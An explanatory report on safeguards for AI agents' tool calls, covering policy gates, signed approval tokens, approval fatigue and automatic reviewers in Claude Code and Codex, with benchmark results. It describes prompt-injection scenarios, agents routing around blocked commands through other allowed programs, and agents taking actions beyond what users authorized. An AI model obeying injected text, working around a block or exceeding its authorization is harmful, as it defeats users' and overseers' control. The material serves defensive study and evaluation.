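Developers who build their own agent don't get the permission rules in Claude Code or Codex. They may start from a framework, a library that supplies the agent loop. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. None of the frameworks had a default check that compares a call's argument values with a policy and blocks the call if they violate it.

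LangChain and LangGraph find the tool the model named, usually check the form of its input, and run it. Developers can attach callbacks that observe each call, but a callback's return value doesn't reliably block the call. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model and doesn't record a security event. Stripe's toolkit restricts which actions the agent has, and a shop using it can restrict the access key further. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the amount, customer and other payment details as the model wrote them.

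Developers can add a human approval step to LangChain or LlamaIndex, so the finding applies only to the frameworks' defaults. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't report a vulnerability in any of the frameworks, and the audit excludes Stripe's remote server, which may have its own checks. But the defaults could mislead a developer who sees a framework reject a badly formed amount and assumes that it also checks the payee.

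Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a prepared tool call to change a shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran it against a simulated payment system, and a similar test with LlamaIndex had the same result. Because the call was fixed in advance, the tests show how these frameworks handle a harmful call, but not how often a model would propose one.

### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's proposed fix is ScopeGate, ordinary code that allows or denies each call before a tool runs. No language model takes part in the decision. The operator, the person or company that runs the agent, writes the policy, and ScopeGate applies it in this order:

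1. It denies the call if the operator hasn't listed the tool.
2. It denies the call if a restricted argument, such as the account, isn't on the operator's list of approved values.
3. For payments and refunds, it denies the call unless the amount is a finite number between zero and the operator's ceiling.
4. If the operator requires an *idempotency key*, a unique label that helps a payment service recognize a repeated request, it denies the call when the application hasn't supplied one.
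5. It allows the call only if every check has passed, and treats any error as a denial.

ScopeGate blocked the prepared call at the second check because the approved list contained only the shop's own account. A stranger's text can change the account in the call but not the approved list. Mellafe Zuvic adds that operators must not take any part of the policy from a model's output, even when drafting the policy in advance, because an attacker might have influenced that output.

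In testing, ScopeGate allowed none of 48 unauthorized calls that used tricks such as altered tool names and wrong data types. This result is for a repaired version, because the same tests had shown that an earlier one accepted an amount that wasn't a valid number.

In another test, the model GLM-5.2 acted as an attacker and received the reason each call had failed. In 40 rounds, it made 29 unauthorized calls, all of which ScopeGate denied. Nine other attempts were malformed, and the remaining two were legitimate calls that ScopeGate allowed. ScopeGate also allowed all ten calls in a separate test for false denials. In a third test, three models acting as payment agents received plausible business reasons to change the payout account. Each model attempted the change in all ten of its trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt.

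These results are good evidence that the code applies its policy correctly, but weaker evidence of how it would perform in a business. The same author wrote the gate and ran the tests, and the payments were simulated. Ten legitimate calls are too few to rule out frequent mistakes. A gate that wrongly denied 26% of such calls would allow all ten about 5% of the time.

Writing the policy would be the hardest part for many businesses. A shop can easily list its one payout account, but its refunds go to thousands of customers. If the list contained all their accounts, a dishonest customer could redirect someone else's refund to their own account. The operator could instead load only the current customer's account at the start of each conversation, but the shop's software would have to identify that customer without relying on the model.

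ScopeGate's spending limit also applies to each call separately, so many small payments could add up to a large loss. Surapani and colleagues list "aggregation bounds", limits on what separately permitted actions can do together, among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

### How well coding agents' protections work

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) tested protections that coding agents already include. They first surveyed 40 products for ten kinds of security setting. Of the 400 combinations of product and setting, they confirmed that 205 existed and 83 didn't, but couldn't determine the other 112. Users had to turn on 109 of the 205 themselves. That count includes automatic approval, a setting that removes a protection. Excluding it, 83 of 175 confirmed settings (47%) were off by default.

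The researchers then ran 2,500 trials on six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. All six used GLM-5.2, so differences between products came mainly from the harness. The 23 tasks included misleading instructions in places such as project documents, settings files and tool results. Each task had separate checks for the requested work and for harmful effects, such as deleting a file or leaking a key. The table gives the share of each type of check that was met, with the protection off and then on.

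| Protection | Harmful effects, off → on | Requested work, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| A model reviews permission requests | 95.6% → 29.2% | 95.4% → 77.1% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of blocked commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Limits on MCP tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
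| Limits on file paths | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Filter for injected text (one product) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Each protection was tested on a different set of two to four tasks, so the rows can't be used to rank the protections. They do show that a protection interferes more with the user's task when the attack and the task need the same access. Network isolation, for example, stopped a planted program from sending data out but also stopped the agent from downloading packages it needed. The list of blocked commands improved the requested work, because some attacks would have spoiled that work, such as by copying a signing key into a report.

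With permission review on, harmful effects ranged from none in Qwen Code to 81.7% in Codex, although the same model answered the permission requests in each product. One possible reason for the difference is that Codex asks only about certain actions, so a harmful command inside its sandbox might never reach the reviewer. In Qwen Code, review also reduced the share of requested work completed from 94.6% to 50.0%. No people answered permission requests in this test, so it doesn't show how well users would do.

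Limits on file paths were just as uneven. They cut harmful effects from 100% to zero in Codex but left them at 97.5% in Claude Code. Claude Code's limits may have covered its built-in file tools but not the planted scripts, though Zhu and colleagues don't establish the cause.

Half of the harmful effects still occurred when agents were restricted to a list of allowed commands. In one run, Qwen Code blocked a planted program, but the agent then ran it through another program on the list. The task did not require the planted program, since the agent completed the same task without it in a separate run.

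### What restrictions cost without an attack

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, August 2026) measured how restrictions affect ordinary work. The study gave 12 models 89 programming and system administration tasks, with three attempts at each task under three levels of restriction. At the loosest level, the agent had full administrator rights and open network access. The middle level removed only the administrator rights. At the strictest level, the agent could reach only 205 approved internet domains and write to only a few folders. The study didn't test whether the restrictions stopped attacks.

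At the strictest level, all 12 models completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost per task rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, while its cost rose by 21%. With only three attempts per task, small differences between models may be due to chance.

Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, mostly because agents ran out of time or produced wrong solutions, and rarely because they gave up early. In one model's restricted runs on two tasks, the researchers attributed 97% of the extra cost to workarounds, such as building a program from source code after a download failed. This persistence is useful when a policy blocks a harmless download, but dangerous when the blocked action came from a stranger, as when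 an agent found another way to start the planted program.

An organization can partly predict which tasks a policy will make harder before giving an agent any work. Davidovich and colleagues ran the benchmark's own solutions under the strictest policy, and 50 still worked. Under that policy, the agents' success rate fell from 73.8% to 71.8% on those 50 tasks and from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks that needed a new solution. A company could run its existing scripts under a proposed policy, then adjust the policy or find another method for the tasks that fail.

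## Does an approval cover only what the user approved?

Rules and sandboxes limit what an agent can do, but many calls run because a user approved them. Suppose Priya approves a €40 refund to the customer who returned the coffee grinder. If the amount or the account changes after she clicks "allow", the shop sends a refund she never agreed to, and its records show that she did. To prevent this, the harness must make sure the action it executes is the one the user approved.

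European payment law already limits some approvals to what the user approved. Under Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, part of a regulation on electronic payments, a payment provider must tell the payer the amount and the payee. The code that authorizes the payment is specific to both, and changing either one invalidates it. For a batch of payments, the code is specific to the total and the listed payees, so one approval can cover several payments without becoming a general permission to pay.

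The same principle is harder to apply to an AI agent. A payment has an amount and a payee, but a shell command can start other programs that don't appear in its text. Users also approve whole types of call before the agent has written any of them.

### What can a harness tie an approval to?

Wang proposes tying each approval to seven details. The table applies them to Priya's email tool.

| Detail | What Priya approved | What could happen if the harness ignored it |
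|---|---|---|
| Person | A request from Priya | A colleague's agent uses her approval |
| Agent | The main agent | A subagent sends emails that she isn't reading |
| Session | This morning's conversation | An agent uses the approval next month for another job |
| Tool | The email sender | The agent issues a refund |
| Arguments | One recipient, subject and message | The email goes to someone else |
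| Scope | Any email to the manufacturer | The agent emails any address |
| Expiry | One hour | An agent left running overnight keeps sending |

A session limit and an expiry time can't replace each other. With only a one-hour expiry, a new conversation could use the approval ten minutes later, and with only a session limit, the approval would stay usable for as long as someone left the session running. An early version of Wang's design didn't tie approvals to an agent or a session. A subagent could therefore have used the main agent's approval, because every detail the design did check would have matched.

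When Priya approves one email, the harness can record the call's exact arguments, here the recipient and text. A standing grant covers calls that haven't been made yet, so the harness can record only its scope, as a pattern such as Sam's `npm test *`, and check whether later calls match.

Many products tie an approval to the tool rather than to the exact command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, lists LangChain's approval step and ChatGPT Actions among them.

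A standing grant can also be much narrower than a typical "don't ask again" rule. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes an approval system in which a user who ticks "allow similar" fixes every argument, including recipients and accounts, except amounts, which have a ceiling, and free text, which has a maximum length. The grant applies to one tool in one session and has an expiry and a maximum number of uses. If Priya had given such a grant when her agent emailed a repair manual, it would have covered further emails to that customer but not an email to the stranger. In simulations, these grants helped an approver who usually checked the details but hurt a careless one, because one careless click also approved later calls.

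### Testing approvals in Claude Code

Wang tested whether Claude Code, version 2.1.197, stays within what a user has approved. The tasks were ordinary programming jobs with no injected text. Wang wrote the permissions into the settings in advance, gave the agent a task and recorded every tool call before it ran. Each test included something the agent could reach or change only by going beyond the approval, such as a file containing a marker. Each test had 19 or 20 runs, excluding those that crashed.

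| What the settings allowed | Outcome beyond the approval | Runs with that outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching pages from one web domain | The agent used the shell to reach a different address | 0 of 19 |
| Running a project's tests | The test program read a file that the approval didn't mention | 20 of 20 |
| Displaying files, under a rule meant to represent one saved in an earlier session | The agent used the rule in a new session | 20 of 20 |
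| Displaying files | A different program with the same name ran and changed a file | 20 of 20 |
| Running one script, for the main agent | A subagent ran the script | 18 of 19 |
| Saving work to the project's history with one exact command | The saved work included an unrelated edit | 9 of 20 |

The web test is the closest to Priya's problem, in which she approves one tool and the agent tries to use another. The agent tried to use the shell in all 19 runs, and Claude Code refused every time, so permission to fetch web pages didn't also let the agent use the network through the shell. With 19 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate extends to about 17%. The result also depends on the user not having allowed the shell separately.

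The other results depend on Wang's definition of what each approval permits. Under that definition, an approval covers only the agent and session that received it, unless the settings extend it to others. The approval is also limited to effects that its text names or that the command directly produces. Wang chose these rules before presenting the results but didn't ask users what they thought they were approving.

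Anthropic's rules are looser, since they extend saved command approvals to later sessions and the parent's permissions to built-in subagents. Both outcomes are therefore intended behavior, not bugs in the permission check, though they break a stricter rule. They may still surprise users, especially those who clicked "don't ask again" just to finish the current task.

The later-session result has two further weaknesses. Wang wrote the rule into the settings and treated it as an old one, rather than saving an approval in one session and using it in another. The approved command also only displayed the contents of files, and Anthropic's current documentation lists it among the read-only commands that normally need no prompt. If that was also true of the version Wang tested, the command would have run even without a saved rule, so the 20 successes are weak evidence of how long approvals last.

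The test with a substituted program used the same command, so its approval may not have mattered either. The result is still informative about the check, because Claude Code looked at the command's name and had no information about which program would run under that name. In one run, the model reasoned that it shouldn't use permission to read files to change them, and it made no change itself, but the substituted program had already made one.

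Claude Code never caught the unrelated edit, though the 9 of 20 in the last row could suggest that it did about half the time. The project had a setting that added every changed file whenever someone saved work to its history. In nine runs, the agent saved its work with the approved command, and the unrelated edit was saved too. In ten others, the agent tried a narrower command that named only the file it had been working on, but Claude Code refused it because the wording didn't match the approved command. In the remaining run, the agent never tried to save anything.

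The scoring behind two of the counts was also imperfect. Wang's software first counted only 16 of the 20 failures in the test with the project's test program, because it marked a run as safe if Claude Code refused any call, even when the program had already read the file. A manual check found the other four. In the subagent test, the software confirmed that the script had run and that a subagent had made some call, but not that the subagent's call had run the script. Wang inferred this from the task's instructions, which told the main agent not to run the script itself.

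Another test looked at the short description the model writes for an approval prompt. In 2 of 20 runs, the description didn't name the file the command touched. This was an automated comparison of words, so it can't show whether a person would have misunderstood the prompt.

The study is a working draft, dated 22 September 2026, and covers one harness and one model, which Wang identifies as a version of Claude Sonnet 5. All 138 recorded runs began with additional plugin instructions and a summary of a previous session, so the agent was responding to more than the task, and the runs may not have been independent. Wang built the projects to contain the hidden program and the automatic setting, so the rates measure how Claude Code behaves when such things are present, not how often they occur in real projects.

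Wang tried to repeat the study on OpenAI's Codex and found no approval step for individual calls in the mode that scripts can run. It wasn't clear whether that version worked this way or the setup was wrong, so there are no comparable figures for Codex.

Because the tasks contained no attacker's text, the study doesn't measure how often a stranger could exploit these gaps.

### When the call fits but its effects don't

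An approval can fail in two ways. The harness may run a call that the approval doesn't cover, as when a subagent uses an approval that Priya gave only to the main agent. Or the call may match the approval exactly but have effects that the approval doesn't cover. Suppose Priya approves an email to the warehouse team's usual address, and someone has added an outside contractor to that mailing list. The person, agent, tool, address and text all match what she approved, but the contractor gets the email too.

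Wang expresses this with a grant G, a call c and the state of the computer σ at the moment the call runs. D_G(c) is true if the call fits the grant. E(c, σ) is everything the call does, including what other programs do because of it, and Perm_G(c) is the set of effects that the grant permits. An approval fails if the harness runs the call without asking again and

¬D_G(c) or E(c, σ) ⊈ Perm_G(c)

The left side is true when the call doesn't fit the grant, and the right side is true when the call does something the grant doesn't permit. The harness can work out the left side from the call and its records of who made the call, but these aren't enough to work out the right side, because the call's effects also depend on σ. In the mailing-list example, σ includes the list of members, which isn't in the call.

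By Wang's definition, the subagent and later-session results are calls outside the grant. The test program, the substituted program and almost all of the unrelated edits are effects outside it. In the one exception, the agent added a harmless status check to the approved command, so the call no longer matched the grant exactly. Wang suggests that Claude Code's matching was too loose to detect the addition. A simpler explanation, from Anthropic's documentation, is that Claude Code checks each part of a combined command separately and allows read-only parts such as a status check.

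### What a signed token can and can't fix

Wang's proposed defense is a signed approval token. When the user approves something, a program separate from the model computes

token = H_k(person, agent, session, tool, hash(arguments), scope, expiry)

H_k is a keyed hash, a short code that only a program with the secret key k can compute. Changing any of the seven details changes the code. Before each later call, a second program finds a grant that the call fits, recomputes the code from the call's details and looks for a matching token that hasn't expired. If it finds none, it refuses the call.

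For a standing grant, the token contains the approved pattern instead of the arguments, because no exact command exists yet when the user approves the grant. Any command that fits the pattern will then match, provided the other details are the same.

Wang tested the token by replaying the recorded calls from 118 runs through this check. The replay did not include the substituted-program test, which Wang added later.

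| Outcome beyond the approval | Without the token | With the token |
|---|---|---|
| A subagent ran the script | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| The agent used an earlier session's rule | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The test program read an unmentioned file | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| The saved work included an unrelated edit | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| The prompt's description omitted the file | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
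| The agent reached another address through the shell | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

The token stopped every call from the wrong agent or session because the agent or session didn't match the approval. It didn't stop the test program from reading the other file, because the command that ran the program matched the approved agent, session and pattern, and the program read the file only after the check. A substituted program should also pass the check, because the name in the command doesn't change.

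The count for the unrelated edit fell from nine to eight because the token required the exact approved command, which blocked the run in which the agent had added a status check. The same edit went through in the other eight runs, so the drop isn't evidence that the token can detect side effects.

The check can be strict and still let an unrelated edit through. In one live run, the agent made six shell calls, and the check refused five that only inspected the project. It allowed the sixth, the approved command, which also added the unrelated edit to the project's history.

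A replay can't show what an agent does after a refusal. In six live runs, three with a subagent and three with an earlier session's rule, the check blocked every unwanted use of an approval, but the agent never finished its task. That was partly because Wang had told the main agent in the subagent runs not to run the script itself. Wang hasn't tested whether the token can allow a handover the user wants while blocking one the user doesn't, so it's unclear how much useful work the token would prevent.

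The token is also only as secure as its key, which the prototype stores on the same computer and under the same user account as the agent. A real product would have to keep the key somewhere the agent can't reach.

### Keeping the approved call unchanged

Wang's tests concern approvals that cover more than the user approved. When agent software pauses for a person's decision and resumes later, the call may also change during the pause. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten libraries and programs for running agents and could measure this in eight approval mechanisms. Three always ran the approved call, one did so with an exception, and four could run a different one. The audit didn't cover Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor. *Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) similarly found that some products ran a changed action after a person had approved the original, while the OpenAI Agents SDK rejected the change.

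A developer can prevent changes to a call after approval more easily than unwanted side effects. In the system that Kodathala and colleagues built, a separate gateway stores the call when it requests approval and later executes the stored copy. If the agent sends different arguments after the approval, the gateway rejects them. This stopped every such attempt in their tests, but it doesn't help with calls that need no approval.

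Few systems keep good evidence of what a user agreed to. By the team's reading, none of the ten produces a signed approval record that an outsider could verify. If Priya's shop disputed a refund, its logs might show that someone had approved a call, but the shop couldn't prove that the approved call was the one that ran.

### Approving effects

To catch an unwanted side effect, the harness needs information about what a call will do. It could record the computer's state when the user approves the call and ask again if anything has changed by the time the call runs. Wang points out that this would have caught none of the failures in the study, because the hidden program and the automatic setting were already there when the approval began. The harness would instead have to examine the project before asking for approval and warn the user that saving one file will save the others too. Wang didn't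 build this check, which would require either software that can predict what a project's scripts will do or a model that can judge it.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a check that covers some of a tool call's effects. Before the call runs, the host computer confirms that the call, its sensitive arguments and how the receiving program will interpret them are all authorized for the same action. For a database command, the authorization would have to cover what the command does as well as access to the database. The check relies on a trusted description of the receiving program, so it could miss an effect that the description omits.

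Several calls can also break a user's rule in combination even when each one is acceptable, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes. Suppose Priya has told her agent never to send customer records outside the shop. The agent copies some into a file called "fault summary", and an hour later it proposes emailing that file to the manufacturer, whose address she has approved. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look normal in the approval prompt, and a token would also match.

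The paper's solution is to ask users to approve consequences. A monitor records which tools the agent has used and which files came from which others, without relying on the agent's own account. When the agent proposes the email, the monitor works out the combined effect and compares it with Priya's original rule. She would then learn that the "fault summary" contains customer records. If the monitor lacks the evidence to tell whether the email would break her rule, it reports that separately from a violation. According to the paper, a summary of consequences also introduces risks. An obvious one is that Priya may stop checking anything the summary leaves out.

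## Do people and automatic reviewers stop the unapproved call?

An approval prompt protects Priya only if she reads it. When her agent proposes emailing customer records to a stranger, the prompt may show the outside address, but she may still click "allow" because the last forty prompts were harmless. Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second model answer most of these prompts. Both companies argue that people answer them badly, and the evidence mostly supports that claim. The models catch some kinds of bad calls better than others.

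### How often do people refuse a dangerous command?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers doing coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company running the study recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

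They refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of the two objected, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the harness had also asked these testers to confirm each command the reviewer passed, it would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer stopped alone.

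Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer's refusal rate stayed the same. The testers' drop is *approval fatigue*, in which people who keep approving harmless calls stop checking them. But some of the drop may be because quick, careless testers got through more prompts and so made up more of the late group.

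The study didn't test injected calls, so its rates could be too high or too low for them. A clearly dangerous command with no connection to the work is easier to spot than an email that looks like a routine fault report, so both the testers and the reviewer might miss more injected calls than planted ones. But the testers weren't protecting their own files, and Priya might take more care with her customers' records. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

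Even so, these doubts can't easily explain such a wide gap. Suppose the model proposes the email in 5% of exposures, as in the earlier invented example, and that the person and the reviewer each let injected calls through as often as they did the planted commands. Over 50 independent exposures, the chance that at least one email goes out is about 89% with the person and 24% with the reviewer.

### What users do with prompts in practice

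Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of those calls are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. They may reject a plan simply because they'd prefer a different approach, but they evidently read some of what an agent shows them. Users might make better decisions if they were asked for approval less often and about larger decisions.

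Many users remove approval prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode, which turns the prompts off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command that began with the word "python". For these users, an automatic reviewer checks calls that no person was checking.

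Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions for harm, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode, the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. But users chose their own mode and may keep manual approval for riskier work, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the reviewer.

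### How auto mode handles a call

Auto mode became the default on Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026, and later versions extended it to interactive sessions on every plan. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 and Anthropic's original account of the design, a call goes through these steps:

1. A scan checks each tool result for injected instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.
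2. The model proposes its next call, and the harness applies the user's deny, ask and allow rules, except for allow rules broad enough to run any code.
3. If no rule settles the matter, reads and edits inside the project folder run without review, except for edits to certain protected files.
4. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. The reviewer first gives a quick yes or no, leaning toward blocking. If it would block the call, it considers the same material again with written reasoning, and the second answer decides.
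5. If the reviewer blocks the call, the agent receives a reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It does not receive tool results or the agent's prose, so third-party text does not reach it directly.

Auto mode also interprets consent strictly. According to Anthropic, a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history unless the user specifically asks for that. For a few actions, such as sending secrets outside, no request is enough, and users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. An organization can add its own rules and list the sites it trusts. Auto mode ignores such lists in a project's own settings files, because otherwise a stranger could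 include exceptions with their code.

This design relies on the user's messages really coming from the user. *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defenses, tested auto mode by using the system prompt to make an agent propose particular calls. Auto mode allowed some and denied others. When the same instruction was in the user's message, it allowed every call, which is largely what it should do if the user asked for them. But if a developer pasted a customer's ticket into the user's message instead of returning it through a tool, the customer's request would look like Priya's.

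### What the reviewer can't know

Hiding tool results from the reviewer also hides facts it may need to judge a call. For example, uploading confidential code may be fine if the repository is private, but it's a leak if the repository is public. Anthropic notes that if the agent runs a command showing that the repository is public, the reviewer doesn't see the output. The reviewer assumes the repository is private unless the user's messages or the repository's host or name suggest otherwise.

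Anthropic has tried to fill such gaps without giving the reviewer the tool results. The harness checks for unsaved changes before a command that would discard them, and passes the answer to the reviewer. Anthropic said in August that auto mode had also begun to check whether the destination of an upload is public, private or trusted. The harness makes both checks, so the agent can't misreport the findings.

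A company can do something similar with a hook, which, since a version released in 2026, can attach a note to a tool result for the reviewer to read. In the order-record example, where a stranger's ticket imitated the address field, a hook could give the reviewer the real address, provided it took the address from the shop's database rather than the ticket's text.

It is now less certain that the reviewer never sees tool results. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers carry out the review as part of the agent's ordinary model requests. Anthropic says that Claude Code leaves tool results out of the requests it sends to the reviewer, but doesn't say the same about reviews on its servers. A company that relies on the reviewer never reading strangers' text should ask which kind of review its sessions get.

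### Codex's reviewer reads more and checks less

OpenAI released Auto-review, its automatic reviewer for Codex, in April 2026. It decides only on requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly requests to go beyond Codex's sandbox. The table compares the two designs, based on OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Calls it reviews | Most shell commands, web requests and outside tools | Requests to leave the sandbox, and tools that need approval |
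| Tool results | Hidden in reviews that Claude Code requests itself | Relevant results shown |
| The agent's writing | Hidden | Messages to the user shown, private reasoning hidden |
| Extra facts | The harness supplies some | The reviewer can look things up, but rarely does |
| Repeated blocks | Prompts the user after 3 in a row or 20 in total | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

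In the order-record example, Codex's reviewer can read the record, so it might notice that the proposed recipient differs from the address on file, but it would also read whatever the stranger wrote. OpenAI accepts more exposure to hostile text so that its reviewer has more information, while Anthropic gives its reviewer less information to reduce that exposure. No published test compares these choices by giving the same reviewer the same injected calls with and without the tool results.

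Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to an automatic reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone all 720 times.

For most actions, the sandbox is the only protection. It can stop a program from sending files out, but an agent can still delete the user's work inside the project folder without approval or review. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that harmful effects remained common in Codex with permission review turned on. OpenAI's own setup combines the reviewer with a mandatory sandbox and a network policy that allows expected sites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

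### How many bad calls get through?

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a bad call or block a good one. The published rates for both vary enormously:

| What the test used | Bad calls missed | Good calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | – | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which Claude went too far | 17% | – |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
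| Real requests at OpenAI that users had approved | – | 0.9% |
| Synthetic cases of Codex going too far | 9.7% | – |
| Synthetic injection cases for Codex | 0.7% | – |
| 253 actions after ambiguous requests to Claude Code | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Anthropic published the first three rates in March 2026. The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic accepted this rate to avoid blocking ordinary calls. The quick first stage missed 6.6% of these actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the second stage cut the wrongly blocked calls to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic says auto mode is a clear improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but arguably a step back for those who check every action carefully.

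The next three rates come from Trębacz and colleagues, who measured OpenAI's reviewer with OpenAI's own tests. The 0.7% for injection covers attempts to run a stranger's code, steal secrets or upload files. The rate rose to 9.8% when they included attempts to delete or tamper with data. They say the reviewer allowed most of those extra cases because the damage wasn't serious, and that researchers often agreed.

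The last row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for maintenance tasks, such as cancelling computing jobs or deleting old files. Each request has a clear purpose but may be vague about its limits. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when similar jobs belong to other people. Fixed rules determined which targets the user had authorized, and a model judged each action against them. A person who rechecked 50 of the judgments agreed with 44.

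Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected a target outside the user's request. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142. There were two separate reasons:

| Route | Actions | Unauthorized actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edits, which skip the reviewer | 93 | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |
| Shell commands, which the reviewer checks | 160 | 64 of 91 | 22 of 69 |

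The file edits make the overall rate look worse than it would be in most projects. In the benchmark, a file in the project folder stands in for a storage service or a job queue, so editing the file counts as deleting the data. With a real storage service, the agent would need a command or a web request, which the reviewer would check. The exemption for file edits matters more in projects that keep live settings or descriptions of their servers in files. Most of these edits occurred in the file-deletion tasks, but even without those tasks, auto mode missed 37 of 58 unauthorized actions, or 64%.

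The reviewer examined 91 unauthorized shell commands and let 64 through. Ji and colleagues suggest that it reacts to how broad an action looks instead of checking whether each target belongs to the user. Checking ownership would require information about the environment, which the agent usually gets from tool results that the reviewer can't read. They also found that the reviewer blocked more actions in high-risk settings, including more that the user had authorized. The rate of wrongly blocked actions rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while the rate of missed unauthorized actions fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

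Auto mode made little difference to how the jobs turned out. Sonnet completed 32.8% of the jobs safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

AmPermBench contains no attacks. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing its 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they built their tasks to test the limits of the user's authorization. An injected email to an unknown address should be easier for a reviewer to catch, because nothing in Priya's request points to it. An email she did request, but addressed to a stranger instead of the customer, is closer to Ji's cases because the action fits the request and only the target is wrong. Ji and colleagues also tested a version from April 2026, which predates the checks Anthropic announced in August.

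### Tests with injected instructions

Anthropic commissioned the outside firm Trajectory Labs to test automatic reviewers against indirect prompt injection in July 2026. The firm wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times against each model. An attack succeeded if it led to an irreversible harmful action, such as leaking private data or committing financial fraud. Anthropic reports these results:

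| | Checks off | Automatic reviewer on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

With the reviewer on, none of the 720 attempts on each of the three Claude models succeeded. But we can learn very little about auto mode from this test, because the models resisted almost everything without it. Without auto mode, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded, or about two in 2,160, so the reviewer and the scan had only about two attacks left to stop. To measure how well a safeguard stops unapproved calls, a tester needs a model that often proposes them.

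There were more of those with GPT-5.6 Sol. About 137 of 720 attacks succeeded in Codex's Full Access mode, which has no sandbox or approvals, and about 42 succeeded with Auto-review, a reduction of roughly two-thirds. The sandbox may account for some of that reduction. The result is also much weaker than the 0.7% in OpenAI's own injection tests would suggest, but the two sets of attacks differed, and Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools, without the protections that OpenAI and Anthropic build into theirs.

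The firm developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the comparison, so an attacker who tailored the text to Opus 5 or to the reviewer might do better. Ten runs of one scenario also aren't ten independent tests. If each scenario either always works or never does, no successful attacks across 72 scenarios is still consistent with failure on about 4% of similar ones. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change the comparison between the companies.

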